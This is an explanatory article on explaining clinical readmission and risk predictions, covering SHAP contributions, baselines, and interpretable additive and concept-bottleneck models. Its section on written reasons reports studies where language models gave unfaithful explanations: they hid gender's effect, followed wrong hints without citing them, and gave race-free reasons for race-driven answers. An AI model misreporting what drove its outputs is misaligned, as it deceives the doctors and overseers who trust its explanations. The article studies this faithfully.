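Repetition also distorts the ranking of factors. If seven passages mention the same admissions and any one of them is enough, each gets 8/7, or about 1.1 points. A list of the top factors could then leave out the admissions and show a weaker factor that the note mentions only once. Overlapping fields in a table can instead fill up the list. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) shows the main factors for a patient with a 93% estimated risk of readmission. The top four are the number of hospital stays ever, in the past 12 months, in the past 6 months and in the past 3 months. A stay last month counts in all four, so a doctor shouldn't treat them as four separate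 warnings.

Statisticians disagree about how much importance a factor should get when another perfectly duplicates it. *Feature Importance* (2023) defends zero as the correct result and calls it debatable whether sharing the credit between the factors solves the problem. According to *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021), it should be impossible to estimate the importance of one factor among perfectly correlated ones. Both works concern importance across a whole dataset, but the same difficulty arises for a single patient.

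Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, show that partial overlap causes the same problem. In their example, one factor influences a second, the second influences a third, and only the third directly influences the outcome. Once the third is known, the others add nothing, but their Shapley values are 2/6 and 5/6, against 11/6 for the third. Zheng and Raskutti replace the average with the smallest contribution that a factor makes in any order. This suits their aim of deciding which factors a model needs, but it works badly for exact copies. Both copies of the 78-year-old's admissions would get zero, and a developer who dropped both for that reason would lose the information.

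To explain one estimate, it is probably better to treat all mentions of a fact as one factor and delete them together. The admissions then get 8 points under either method. Finding every mention is the hard part, since about half the words in the notes that Steinkamp and colleagues studied were duplicates.

### The baseline and the altered records

Every contribution is relative to a baseline, which in the first example was the 12% estimate for a record with neither factor. Rago and colleagues compared each patient with a healthy 40-year-old of the same sex, so being 65 added 28.7 points to the woman's risk. If they had compared her with a healthy 65-year-old, her age would have added nothing. Lundberg and Lee use the model's average prediction as the baseline.

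The choice of baseline can reverse the ranking of factors. A doctor on a heart failure ward might want to compare the 78-year-old with patients who have also had earlier admissions. The baseline is then 20%, missed doses get all of the remaining 14 points, and earlier admissions get none, although the model and its estimate haven't changed. A chart that doesn't state its baseline is therefore hard to interpret.

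Developers also have to decide what "removing" a factor means. Most models can't handle a blank field, so the developer fills it with values from other patients and averages the estimates. These values can come from patients in general or only from patients who match on the remaining factors. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) compares the two methods, which give different results when factors are correlated.

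Suppose a model reads only the field for earlier admissions and estimates a risk of 20% for patients who have had any and 12% for the rest. Half of all patients have had earlier admissions, and exactly those patients receive home nursing. The average estimate is 16%. For a patient with both, filling in missing values from patients in general gives 4 percentage points to earlier admissions and none to home nursing. Filling them in from patients who match on the known values gives 2 points to each. Home nursing gets credit, even though the model never reads that field, because earlier admissions can be inferred from it.

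Using values from patients in general avoids this error but can create impossible records. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* gives the example of someone under 16 with a driving licence. In a hospital, the altered table might show no earlier admissions while the note describes two. The training data probably contained few such records, so the model's estimates for them, which are used to calculate the contributions, may be unreliable. A hospital can't tell from the name SHAP which approach the developers used. Lundberg and Lee define it with matching patients, but they also describe shortcuts that treat the factors as independent.

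### From words to clinical concepts

A tabular model's factors, such as age and earlier admissions, are already defined. With a note, somebody has to decide which pieces of text to delete to measure their contributions. Single words are easy to delete, but the results can mislead. If a note contains "denies chest pain", deleting "denies" leaves "chest pain", as if the patient had it. Single tokens can be even less useful. Patro and colleagues describe a medical model that splits "chhati", a Hindi word for chest that appears in mixed Hindi and English notes, into three fragments, and a contribution for one fragment would mean nothing to a doctor.

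Deleting whole facts is more useful. *ProMed* (2025), a paper on a medical language model that asks patients questions, divided patient descriptions into short factual statements, mixed in irrelevant ones, and checked whether the relevant facts ranked highest. On a measure of the top-ranked fact, Shapley values scored 96%, and testing each fact on its own scored 80%. This supports Shapley values when facts work in combination. But the test rewarded medically relevant facts, which the model did not necessarily use. If a model relies on an irrelevant fact, a faithful explanation should rank that fact near the top.

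Different wordings of the same factor also need to be grouped. "Missed doses", "poor adherence" and "often forgets her tablets" may all describe the same problem, and deleting one leaves the others in the record. Another language model can group them, but any mistakes it makes become part of the explanation.

Some systems can't show contributions in terms of concepts. The two note-derived inputs that ranked highly in Patro and colleagues' model appear on their chart as "bert_dim_15" and "bert_dim_29", which are positions in a compressed embedding. Their chart for one low-risk patient includes the symptoms that a language model extracted from the note in a single bar labelled "702 other features".

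### A readmission chart

Adisa (2026), in *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction*, provides a clearer display. The model is a collection of decision trees, not a language model, and uses 26 fields from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database. It ranks patients modestly well, with an AUC of 0.689. Earlier admissions dominate its estimates. Their average contribution, ignoring the sign, is 0.085, about four times that of the number of medicines, which comes next. Here are the largest contributions for one 57-year-old patient:

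| Factor | Patient's value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions in the past 12 months | 2 | +0.1223 |
| Number of medicines | 15 | −0.0271 |
| Length of stay | 3.77 days | −0.0046 |
| Number of procedures | 2 | +0.0045 |
| Score for chronic diseases | 1 | −0.0042 |

The baseline and the contributions are in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. The baseline of −1.2554 corresponds to a risk of 22.2%. Adding the 0.1223 for the earlier admissions gives −1.1331, or 24.4%. The longest bar on the chart therefore represents an increase of about 2 percentage points, though a doctor could easily read it as 12.

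Those 2 points could still affect the patient's care, because the model flags anyone with an estimate above 22.85%. The ten contributions that Adisa lists for this patient bring the estimate to about 23.8%. Without the earlier admissions, it would be about 21.7%, below the threshold.

The bar for medicines is also easy to misread. Across all patients, more medicines tend to raise the model's estimates, but this patient's 15 medicines lowered the estimate slightly. The effect may depend on the patient's other factors, or 15 may not be a high number for this hospital's patients. The bar doesn't mean that taking more medicines would keep the patient out of hospital.

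### Predictors and causes

A doctor could read the bar for the 78-year-old's missed doses in three ways, and each needs different evidence:

| Reading | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Missed doses raised this estimate by 9 points | Runs of the model on altered records |
| Patients who miss doses are readmitted more often | Outcomes of many patients |
| Taking every dose would lower this patient's risk | A trial, or a study that rules out other explanations |

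The chart supports only a statement about the model's estimate, and only for the chosen baseline and way of altering records. Calculating contributions doesn't require knowing whether any patient came back, so even a model that ranks patients no better than chance has contributions that add up in the same way.

Even if missed doses predict readmission, preventing them may not reduce readmissions much. Patients who miss doses may also have memory problems or live alone, and a pill organiser wouldn't change either. Similarly, the contribution of earlier admissions to a prediction doesn't show whether a follow-up call would prevent the next one, although Adisa calls earlier admissions "directly actionable" through outreach and follow-up by phone or video. The model may be useful for choosing whom to call, but a separate study is needed to show whether the calls prevent readmission.

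A pneumonia project from the 1990s shows how dangerous it can be to confuse these readings. The project was meant to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home. Caruana and colleagues recount that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a simpler system trained on the same data learned a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

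Patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because they usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was very effective. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that patients with asthma probably also noticed breathing problems sooner and sought help faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 11% of other patients died, 5% of patients with asthma died after intensive care, and 20% of them would have died without it. A model trained on these records would estimate that patients with asthma had a 5% risk of death. A hospital that sent them home because of this low estimate could raise their risk to 20%.

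In this case, asthma lowered the estimated risk of death and did predict survival under the care that patients were receiving, but it didn't protect anyone. Caruana points out that the same model could be suitable for an insurer forecasting deaths, since the insurer's forecast doesn't change who goes to intensive care. The model is unsafe for deciding whom to admit, because acting on its estimate removes the treatment that made the estimate correct.

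The case is also evidence that thorough testing cannot replace explanations. The test patients had received the same care as the training patients, so a model that treated asthma as protective would score well on them. A trial in which the model's predictions determined admissions might have revealed the problem, but patients might have died as a result. The project's researchers noticed the problem by reading the rule, and they decided not to use the neural networks because those might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see.

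A 2015 study by Caruana and colleagues supported that concern. They trained a newer model, whose terms people can inspect directly, on data from 14,199 of the project's patients. The model learned the asthma pattern again. It also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, perhaps for the same reason, and the original rules had not revealed either of these patterns.

Fixing such a model takes judgement. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes a later pneumonia model whose developers set the effect of asthma to zero. They call this edit conservative because asthma should arguably raise the risk. Caruana warns that deleting the asthma field from the data doesn't solve the problem. This is probably because other information, such as an inhaler prescription, can stand in for the field. This would be even harder to prevent with a language model, because the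 word "asthma" may remain in the notes.

### What contributions can and can't reveal

Contributions are useful for exposing a model's reliance on something odd. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether messages came from an online forum about Christianity or one about atheism. It classified 94% of test messages correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were from the atheism forum. On websites about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57%. A version trained without many of these words reached 69%, although it had scored lower on the original test. A clinical model could go wrong in the same way if, for example, only the ward with the sickest patients used a certain note template.

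They also ran a small experiment with a classifier deliberately trained to recognise wolves by the snow behind them. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 participants trusted it, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Snow is easy to recognise as irrelevant, but a doctor may find it much harder to spot a misleading clinical factor that sounds sensible.

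Contributions can also reveal data errors. When Caruana and colleagues plotted how heart rate affected the pneumonia model's estimates, the curve had a strange shape. They checked the data and found that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0, and none had a value between 40 and 120. Apparently, whoever prepared the data had entered every normal heart rate as 0. A doctor who saw a heart rate of 0 on a patient's chart would probably question it too.

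None of these methods can show the steps between the record and the estimate. They use only the model's inputs and outputs, so two models that give the same estimates for every version of a record also have the same contributions, however differently they work. For example, a doctor might see the same 9 points for missed doses whether the model added them because it links missed doses to fluid building up in the lungs or because nurses at that hospital mostly write about missed doses when they already expect a patient to come back.

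## Reasons the model writes, and whether they drove the estimate

Factor contributions can't show why missed doses raised the 78-year-old's estimate, but a language model can write an explanation. It might write that missed doses let fluid build up, that two admissions in a year suggest unstable heart failure, and that readmission is therefore likely. A doctor would probably find this convincing, but the model could have written the same explanation even if the missed doses had played no part in the estimate.

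### Plausible and faithful

An explanation is plausible if a knowledgeable reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it names what drove the model's output. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, give an example of a plausible explanation that isn't faithful. They asked GPT-3.5 a hundred times whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74% of the time, citing things like her problem-solving skills. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Gender clearly affected the answers, but none of the explanations mentioned it.

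An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) measured what raised or lowered a model's estimates of death within 30 days of leaving hospital. Notes of a soft abdomen, normally a reassuring finding, had one of the strongest upward effects. Most doctors would reject this as a reason to expect death, but an explanation that listed it would be useful because it would warn them that something is wrong with the model.

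Doctors can tell from reading an explanation whether it is plausible, but not whether it is faithful. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five doctors rated chatbot answers for qualities such as logical consistency and medical accuracy. They saw only the question and the answer, so they were rating plausibility, although the paper calls the ratings measures of faithfulness. In a small review in *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025), a senior endocrinologist read a system's explanations of risk predictions from real clinical notes. Some closely matched the specialist's own judgement, while others sounded sensible but put too much emphasis on weak or irrelevant signs. The review couldn't show whether those signs had affected the predictions.

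### Why written reasons are a further output

A generative model calculates each token from the text so far. If it writes "34%" before its reasons, the reasons are a likely continuation of the patient's record, the number and a request for an explanation. No part of the program records how the model calculated the number and translates that record into words.

The reasons may still be right, since the model produces them from the same record and with the same network as the estimate. But its training text probably contained many explanations of why patients with heart failure return to hospital, so it can write a convincing one regardless of what produced the estimate.

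If the model writes its reasons before its estimate, they become part of the text from which it calculates the estimate, so they can influence it. In an extreme case, Jang and colleagues found that a verdict at the end of the reasoning almost determines the next word. But the record is also part of the input, so a fact can change the estimate without appearing in the reasons. Training doesn't necessarily correct this, since a reward like Turtel and colleagues' doesn't depend on whether the reasons are accurate.

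To find out whether the model really used the missed doses, somebody has to change them in the input and see whether the estimate changes. Asking the model is not enough, because its reply is more text from the same process. Atakishiyev and colleagues also warn that it remains unclear whether the reasoning models give is faithful to their output.

### Three tests on exam questions

Three studies did this with MedQA, a collection of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Most of the questions they used describe a patient and offer several possible answers.

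Matton and colleagues took 30 questions and had GPT-4o list the concepts in each, such as the patient's vital signs, and rewrite the question without each one in turn. They collected 50 responses to every version. A concept's causal effect was the difference between the model's answers with and without it:

effect = Σ over answers y of P(y | altered) × log[ P(y | altered) / P(y | original) ]

A concept's effect is zero if removing the concept leaves the probability of every answer unchanged. The faithfulness score is the correlation, across concepts, between this effect and how often the explanations cite the concept as a reason. The score is high when explanations mostly cite the concepts with the largest effects.

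GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. These models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The 90% intervals are also wide, from 0.18 to 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude, so the study doesn't establish that the oldest model was the most faithful.

The individual cases are more informative. One question describes a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice, insists that she is fat and refuses hospital meals, and it asks for the best long-term treatment. These are some of the results for Claude:

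| Concept | Causal effect | Explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental state on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

The concept with the largest effect never appeared in the explanations, while nearly all of them cited two concepts with much smaller effects.

Afolabi and colleagues tested three newer models (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on 100 questions. Each model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, and had to quote the part of the question that each step relied on. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

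The paper also reports that removals improved answers at a higher rate than they harmed them, and interprets this as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. But the two rates have very different denominators. For GPT-5, the improvement rate is based on about 8 questions it first got wrong, and the harm rate on about 92 it got right. Average accuracy fell slightly for all three models, so removals probably harmed more answers than they improved.

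In another experiment, the researchers added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B." When the hint was wrong, GPT-5 chose the hinted answer 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. The hint appeared in Claude's explanations in 51% of the wrong-hint cases, but almost never in GPT-5's or Gemini's. The researchers also tested a subtler cue, making B the correct answer in every worked example, and the models wrongly chose B in only 1% or 2% of cases. In a hospital record, an earlier doctor's guess, copied from note to note, might influence a model the way the explicit hint did.

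Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested six models on 150 questions. Each model answered and named five key concepts, which the researchers then removed from the question one at a time. Removing a cited concept changed the answer in only 23.3% of cases. The share was 21.2% when the original answer was correct and 39.8% when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that models may reach correct answers through shortcuts and then justify them with plausible medical language.

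### What an unchanged answer can show

These percentages don't show that the models ignored the other concepts. Suppose a model gives a diagnosis one point for each clue that supports it, and chooses the diagnosis if it scores at least three. If a question contains five such clues, removing any one leaves four, so the answer stays the same. The test would count none of them as a cause, although the model used them all. If the question contains only three, removing any one changes the answer, and the test would count all three. The 78-year-old's earlier admissions caused the same problem when both the table and the note recorded them.

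This could also explain why correct answers did worse in the test. Models are more likely to be right when many clues point the same way, which is when removing one matters least. The results by difficulty fit this explanation. For MiniMax-M2.5, 3.5% of cited concepts changed the answer when removed from easy questions and 38.2% when removed from hard ones, though only 23 questions were hard. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that removing a term can leave other clues to the same fact in place, and Afolabi and colleagues call their figure a lower bound.

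Chance may have had the opposite effect. When Bolla and colleagues asked each question ten times with some randomness, the models gave the same answer about 88% of the time on average. If they used the same setting for the removal test, some answers would have changed even if nothing had been removed. This would happen most often with unstable answers, which are more likely to be wrong. Their worked example also counts DiGeorge syndrome as a cause of the answer, but the printed case never mentions that diagnosis, so it isn't clear what they removed. Matton and colleagues collected 50 responses per version, which protects better against chance, but they also removed one concept at a time and report difficulty with correlated concepts.

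The percentages are weak evidence in either direction. If removing a fact doesn't change the estimate, the model may have used that fact alongside others or may never have used it.

Omissions are stronger evidence of unfaithfulness, because redundancy can hide a fact's effect but can't account for an explanation that never mentions a fact with a large measured effect, as with the cheerleader's mental state. The wrong hints also changed most answers, yet two of the three models hardly ever mentioned them.

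Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can leave out a hint and still be faithful in what it includes. Any short account of a large calculation has to omit something. A hint might also affect the answer through the written reasoning, for example by leading the model to write medical arguments for option B, which then determine the answer. Zaman and Srivastava tested small models on general questions. When the hint was a professor's opinion and they sampled 16 explanations, one model mentioned it at least once in nearly 90% of cases. When the hint was in the prompt's metadata, sampling more explanations hardly increased the chance that any of them mentioned it. Some omissions may therefore be due to brevity, but a doctor who reads only one explanation will miss the omitted information whatever the reason.

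### Predicting the model's other answers

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) present more favourable evidence in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will answer in similar cases. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on seven datasets, among them ones on heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer recurrence. Each question was a table row turned into sentences, with a yes-or-no answer.

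A model first answered for one person and explained why. Other language models then predicted its answer for a second person from the same dataset, who differed in at most two fields. They did this with and without the explanation, and the score is:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for instance, the explanation has removed 30% of the errors. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations contained useful information. Using real people who differed in up to two fields avoided some of the unnatural cases that edited questions can create.

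However, much of this gain didn't require special knowledge of the model. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. Models probably rely on similar medical knowledge, so one can often predict another's reasons. The remaining gain, 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points depending on the family, suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about its own calculation that other models lack.

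The averages also don't show that in 5–15% of cases, the explanation led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. For breast cancer, these failures were 1.83 times as common when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiotherapy. A doctor might particularly want to know how radiotherapy affected the estimate, since doctors can change treatment.

### Measuring the shift in log-odds

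A readmission estimate can move a long way without changing a yes-or-no answer. At NYUTron's threshold of 7%, a patient counts as a predicted readmission at both 34% and 16%. A better test for risk estimates would therefore measure the size of the change:

1. Get the model's estimate *p* and its written reasons for the full record.
2. Remove or reverse one fact and get a new estimate *p′*.
3. Calculate the shift in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)) − log(p′ / (1 − p′)).
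4. Compare the shift with the weight that the reasons gave to that fact.

Log-odds are useful because they reflect relative changes in small risks. A fall from 2% to 1% and a fall from 51% to 50% are both one percentage point, but the first shifts the log-odds by 0.70 and the second by only 0.04. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel and Heess, 2024) introduced a forerunner of this test that measures the total shift in a model's predicted probabilities, not just whether its answer changes.

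Suppose the developer also asks the model to divide 100 points among its reasons for the 78-year-old's estimate of 34%. The results might look like this:

| Change to the record | New estimate | Shift in log-odds | Points in the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove earlier admissions | 16% | 0.99 | 30 |
| Remove missed doses | 20% | 0.72 | 0 |
| Remove the heart failure code | 31% | 0.14 | 60 |
| Change age from 78 to 68 | 33% | 0.04 | 10 |

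The correlation between the last two columns is about −0.25, which suggests that the reasons are a poor guide to the estimate. But with only four facts the correlation is very imprecise, so the individual rows are more useful. The missed doses had a large effect on the estimate but received no points, while heart failure received most of the points but seems to have had little effect.

The heart failure result needs another check because deleting the code leaves the diagnosis in the notes. Suppose the developer deletes every mention of heart failure, along with the drugs that reveal it, and the estimate falls to 22%. The shift is then 0.60, so the model relied on heart failure and the first test missed it. The model's written reasons still omit the missed doses. Removing facts in pairs can also help, since deleting them one at a time can count a combined effect twice.

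Removing a fact and reversing it are different tests. If the developer deletes the sentence about missed doses, the record has no information about them. Changing the sentence to "takes every dose" adds a reassuring fact, which could lower the estimate further. Either test is reasonable, but the developer should report which one they used.

The test must also use the estimate that the doctor receives. For a model that reasons before answering, this may mean averaging many written estimates for each version of the record, because its output-layer probabilities can be too extreme to use. The points are also written output, and the model might divide them differently on another run.

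*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) found that a simpler test, based only on whether the answer changes, predicted most of the variation in scores from Siegel and Heess's version. The simpler test may be good enough for comparing models over many cases. But it can't help with a patient like the 78-year-old, whose label stays the same after every change in the table.

### Tests on real hospital notes

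The closest clinical example is Ahsan and Wallace (2025), *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* They took summaries of real hospital stays and added a word stating that the patient was African-American or white, leaving the rest unchanged. They asked small Gemma 2 models whether the patient was at risk of a given condition, and measured the difference between the scores for Yes and No just before the model answered, which is the log-odds of Yes against No.

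Changing the stated race from white to African-American raised the log-odds by 0.15 for cocaine abuse, 0.18 for high blood pressure in pregnancy and 0.51 for fibroids (growths in the womb). A shift of 0.51 would raise an estimate of 20% to about 29%. Fibroids are more common among Black women, but the task was to find evidence in the individual patient's history, so Ahsan and Wallace consider this use of race inappropriate. They measured the shifts but didn't compare them with weights in the written reasons.

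In a separate experiment, the researchers examined the reasons the models wrote when judging whether patients were likely to become belligerent. They strengthened a signal inside each model that responds to mentions of Black patients, rather than editing the notes. The share of Yes answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. None of the written reasoning used a race-related word. One sample explanation cited stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition.

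This is a striking but artificial example of plausible reasons obscuring what changed the answer. The researchers changed the answer by strengthening a signal inside the model, so the note often contained nothing about race that the explanation could have cited. That signal also responds to words such as "cocaine" and "incarceration", so strengthening it may have changed more than the patient's apparent race.

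Studies of financial records come closer to the full comparison. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) and *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) both compare models' own explanations with SHAP values calculated for the same models. No study yet seems to compare shifts in a risk estimate with the model's stated weights on real hospital notes.

### Features inside the model

The signal that Ahsan and Wallace strengthened came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the rows of numbers inside a language model into thousands of features, only a few of which are active for any one token. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the text that activates it most strongly. They can then weaken or strengthen the feature and see whether the output changes, which they can't do with a written explanation alone.

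Mu and Chen used this method on models that predict death from discharge notes. For each feature, they estimated how much removing it would lower the predicted log-odds of death. Removing each feature exactly would take a separate run, so they used a faster approximation. On 30 notes, the approximation and exact removal ranked the features almost identically, with an average correlation of 0.976. A feature for palliative care raised the log-odds by 0.18 on average, and one for walking independently lowered them by 0.29. For a patient with a 10% predicted risk, removing the palliative care feature would lower the estimate to about 8.5%.

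These numbers are well tested as measurements of the features' effects, but the features' names are less certain because a language model supplied them. One feature is named in the main results as a flare-up of chronic lung disease, but its sample text mentions a temperature above 101.5, worsening pain and drainage, which looks more like standard advice on when to call a doctor after leaving hospital. A doctor who saw "lung disease" on the list could easily accept it as a sensible reason. Ahsan and Wallace found a more obvious mistake in an existing label, which described a feature as vehicle repairs although it responded to heart valve replacements in hospital notes.

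Features can also miss part of what a model uses. In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) predicted death from a small health-record model's features and from its original internal numbers. When they excluded data that might reveal the outcome, the features had an AUC of 0.836 on MIMIC-IV, compared with 0.914 for the original numbers.

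If a hospital wants to show that a model doesn't use race, a list of features without race on it is weak evidence. In an earlier study, *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025), researchers looked for a small set of internal numbers that represented a patient's gender. According to *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026), they could reliably change the gender, and with it the model's clinical predictions, but race was more spread out. Ahsan and Wallace had the same difficulty with race. Switching off every race feature they had found changed the scores for Yes and No by less than 3%, although editing one word about race had clearly shifted them.

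Mu and Chen also used features to change the model. They suppressed those that responded to line breaks, list markers and the placeholders that replace names in anonymised notes, then trained the later layers without them. The AUC rose from 0.832 to 0.858 in one version and fell from 0.856 to 0.852 in another. Deleting the visible formatting from the notes before training, which doesn't require looking inside the model, raised the first version's AUC almost as much, to 0.855.

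## Systems that build the factors into the calculation

A developer who wants an explanation that matches the estimate can calculate the estimate from the listed factors. A language model turns the record into a short list of facts, and an open formula computes the risk from that list alone. Anyone can then check whether missed doses counted by looking at the calculation, without running a deletion test. However, this guarantees only that the explanation matches the calculation. The language model can still misread the notes when it lists the facts.

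### Scoring each piece of evidence

McInerney, Dickinson and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reducing Diagnostic Errors with Interpretable Risk Prediction*, built such a system for intensive care patients. It estimates the risk that a patient will later receive a diagnosis of cancer, pneumonia or pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs). It works like this:

1. A language model reads each earlier note and answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the patient is at risk of pneumonia.
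2. If the answer is yes, the model writes a short snippet of evidence.
3. A smaller network converts each snippet into a row of numbers, *f(e)*, and multiplying these by the weights for a diagnosis, *w*, gives the snippet a score.
4. The system averages the scores and adds the result to a baseline.

The formula is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + s̄)), where s̄ = (1/E) × Σ w·f(eⱼ)

Here *E* is the number of snippets, and *b* is the log-odds of the diagnosis among the training patients. Suppose a similar system predicts readmission for the 78-year-old, with a baseline of 12% and these invented scores:

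| Snippet | Score | Estimate from this snippet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Two admissions in the past year | +2.0 | 50% |
| Often misses doses | +1.1 | 29% |
| Has heart failure | +0.9 | 25% |

The average score is 4.0 / 3 = 1.33. The baseline risk of 12% is −1.99 in log-odds. Adding the average score gives −1.99 + 1.33 = −0.66, which is a risk of 34%.

A doctor can check this arithmetic but could still misread the list. The heart failure snippet has a positive score but lowers the estimate, because its score is below the average of the others. Without it, the average would rise to 1.55 and the estimate to 39%. Adding an irrelevant snippet with a score of zero would lower the estimate to 27%, and if three notes mentioned the admissions instead of one, the estimate would rise to 40%. McInerney and colleagues used an average because it worked better than the usual sum when the number of snippets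 varied. They also found that individual scores seemed too large, and asked the clinicians testing the system to judge mainly whether each score had the right direction.

The doctor can follow how the scores are averaged and converted to a probability, but not how the snippets were selected, worded and scored. For example, the doctor can see that missed doses scored 1.1 but not why they didn't score 0.3. A snippet can also contain a prediction by the language model, which isn't a finding from the record. One snippet described an irregular heart rhythm and ended with "The patient is at risk of pulmonary edema." Its score may partly reflect that prediction.

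### Fixed questions with fixed weights

A concept bottleneck model is stricter. The language model answers a few yes-or-no questions about each note, and logistic regression adds a fixed weight for each yes. In *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024) warn against allowing answers between 0 and 1, because these can carry hidden information. For example, a model asked whether a bird has a gray breast might answer 0.2 because the breast is blue. The calculation could then use that hint, but a person reading the answers wouldn't know what 0.2 meant.

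Several of the same researchers then developed HACHI, in which clinicians and data scientists review the questions after each round of training. *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) used it to predict brain injury in children who had hit their heads. The final model has five weights: 1.58 for loss of consciousness, 0.73 for an altered mental state, 0.25 for headache, 0.08 for head trauma and −0.22 for walking normally. The only opaque part is how the language model answers the questions, and a doctor can answer them at the bedside instead.

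The short list also revealed a flaw that was not apparent from the AUC. The first version had an AUC of 0.92, but one of its five factors was "brain bleed". Doctors usually learn of a bleed from a scan, and the model was meant to help them decide whether to order one. Many of the children had come from another hospital with a diagnosis already in their notes. Another factor, whether the note mentioned the Glasgow Coma Scale (a standard measure of consciousness), reflected how doctors wrote their notes. After the team excluded the children who already had scan results and reworded the questions, the AUC fell only to 0.90.

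### The cost in accuracy

Restricting the final step could make a model less accurate. McInerney and colleagues compared their additive model with ordinary networks that could combine the evidence in any way. These are the AUCs, with the best ordinary network in each row:

| Input | Additive model | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences from the record | 0.795 | 0.796 |
| Snippets from the language model | 0.733 | 0.740 |

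The open calculation barely reduced performance, while replacing the original sentences with snippets reduced it by about 0.06. Clinicians rated 38% of the snippets useful or very useful, compared with 26% of the original sentences. However, they rated only 53 snippets and 56 sentences, and they had co-authored the paper.

The additive model also found fewer of the patients who went on to receive a diagnosis. With the original sentences, its recall was 20.5%, against 28.8% for the ordinary network. The two ranked patients about equally well, so a lower threshold for the additive model might close much of that gap.

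The loss of accuracy could be larger when factors interact. In the earlier deletion example, the 78-year-old's estimate was 34% with both earlier admissions and missed doses in the record. A model that adds a fixed log-odds score for each factor and matches the other three estimates in that example would give only 26%, because it cannot make missed doses count for more in patients with earlier admissions.

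HACHI did better than existing scores. For kidney injury after surgery, it had an AUC of 0.76 on patients from a later period, compared with 0.67 for an established score. But Feng and colleagues didn't report a comparison with an unrestricted network, so their results don't show how the restriction affects performance.

### Calling an existing risk tool

A developer can connect a language model to an existing formula instead of training a new one. In *Redefining digital health interfaces with large language models*, Imrie, Rauba and van der Schaar (2025) gave GPT-4 access to three tools. The first, QRISK3, is a British formula for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. The second, CHA₂DS₂-VASc, is a points score for stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat. The third was a machine-learning predictor of cardiovascular disease, built with AutoPrognosis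 software.

The doctor types a question, and GPT-4 chooses a tool and fills in the inputs. The tool calculates the risk, and GPT-4 reports it. With the AutoPrognosis predictor, GPT-4 can also request SHAP values, which show how much each factor raised or lowered the estimate. For one sample patient with a risk of 4.2%, age and family history raised the estimate, while being a woman, not smoking and having a low level of lipoprotein(a) (a blood fat) lowered it.

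The connected system correctly answered 126 of 127 questions about cardiovascular risk, while GPT-4 alone answered 56. For stroke risk, the scores were 104 and 79 out of 106. The cardiovascular comparison favored the connected system, however, because 30 of the questions, all of which GPT-4 alone got wrong, required a calculation or explanation from a tool it couldn't use. Imrie and colleagues didn't test the system with clinicians or with badly worded questions.

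Some tools let a doctor inspect more of the calculation than others. Anyone can add up the CHA₂DS₂-VASc points, and QRISK3 is a published formula. The AutoPrognosis predictor is harder to inspect, and the SHAP values used to explain its predictions have the usual limits. How GPT-4 chooses the tool and inputs is also opaque, but a "source" function displays the tool and inputs it chose, so the doctor can compare the inputs with the record.

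The system can also rerun QRISK3 with a lower blood pressure. As with any predictor, the new number doesn't show how much treatment would lower this patient's risk.

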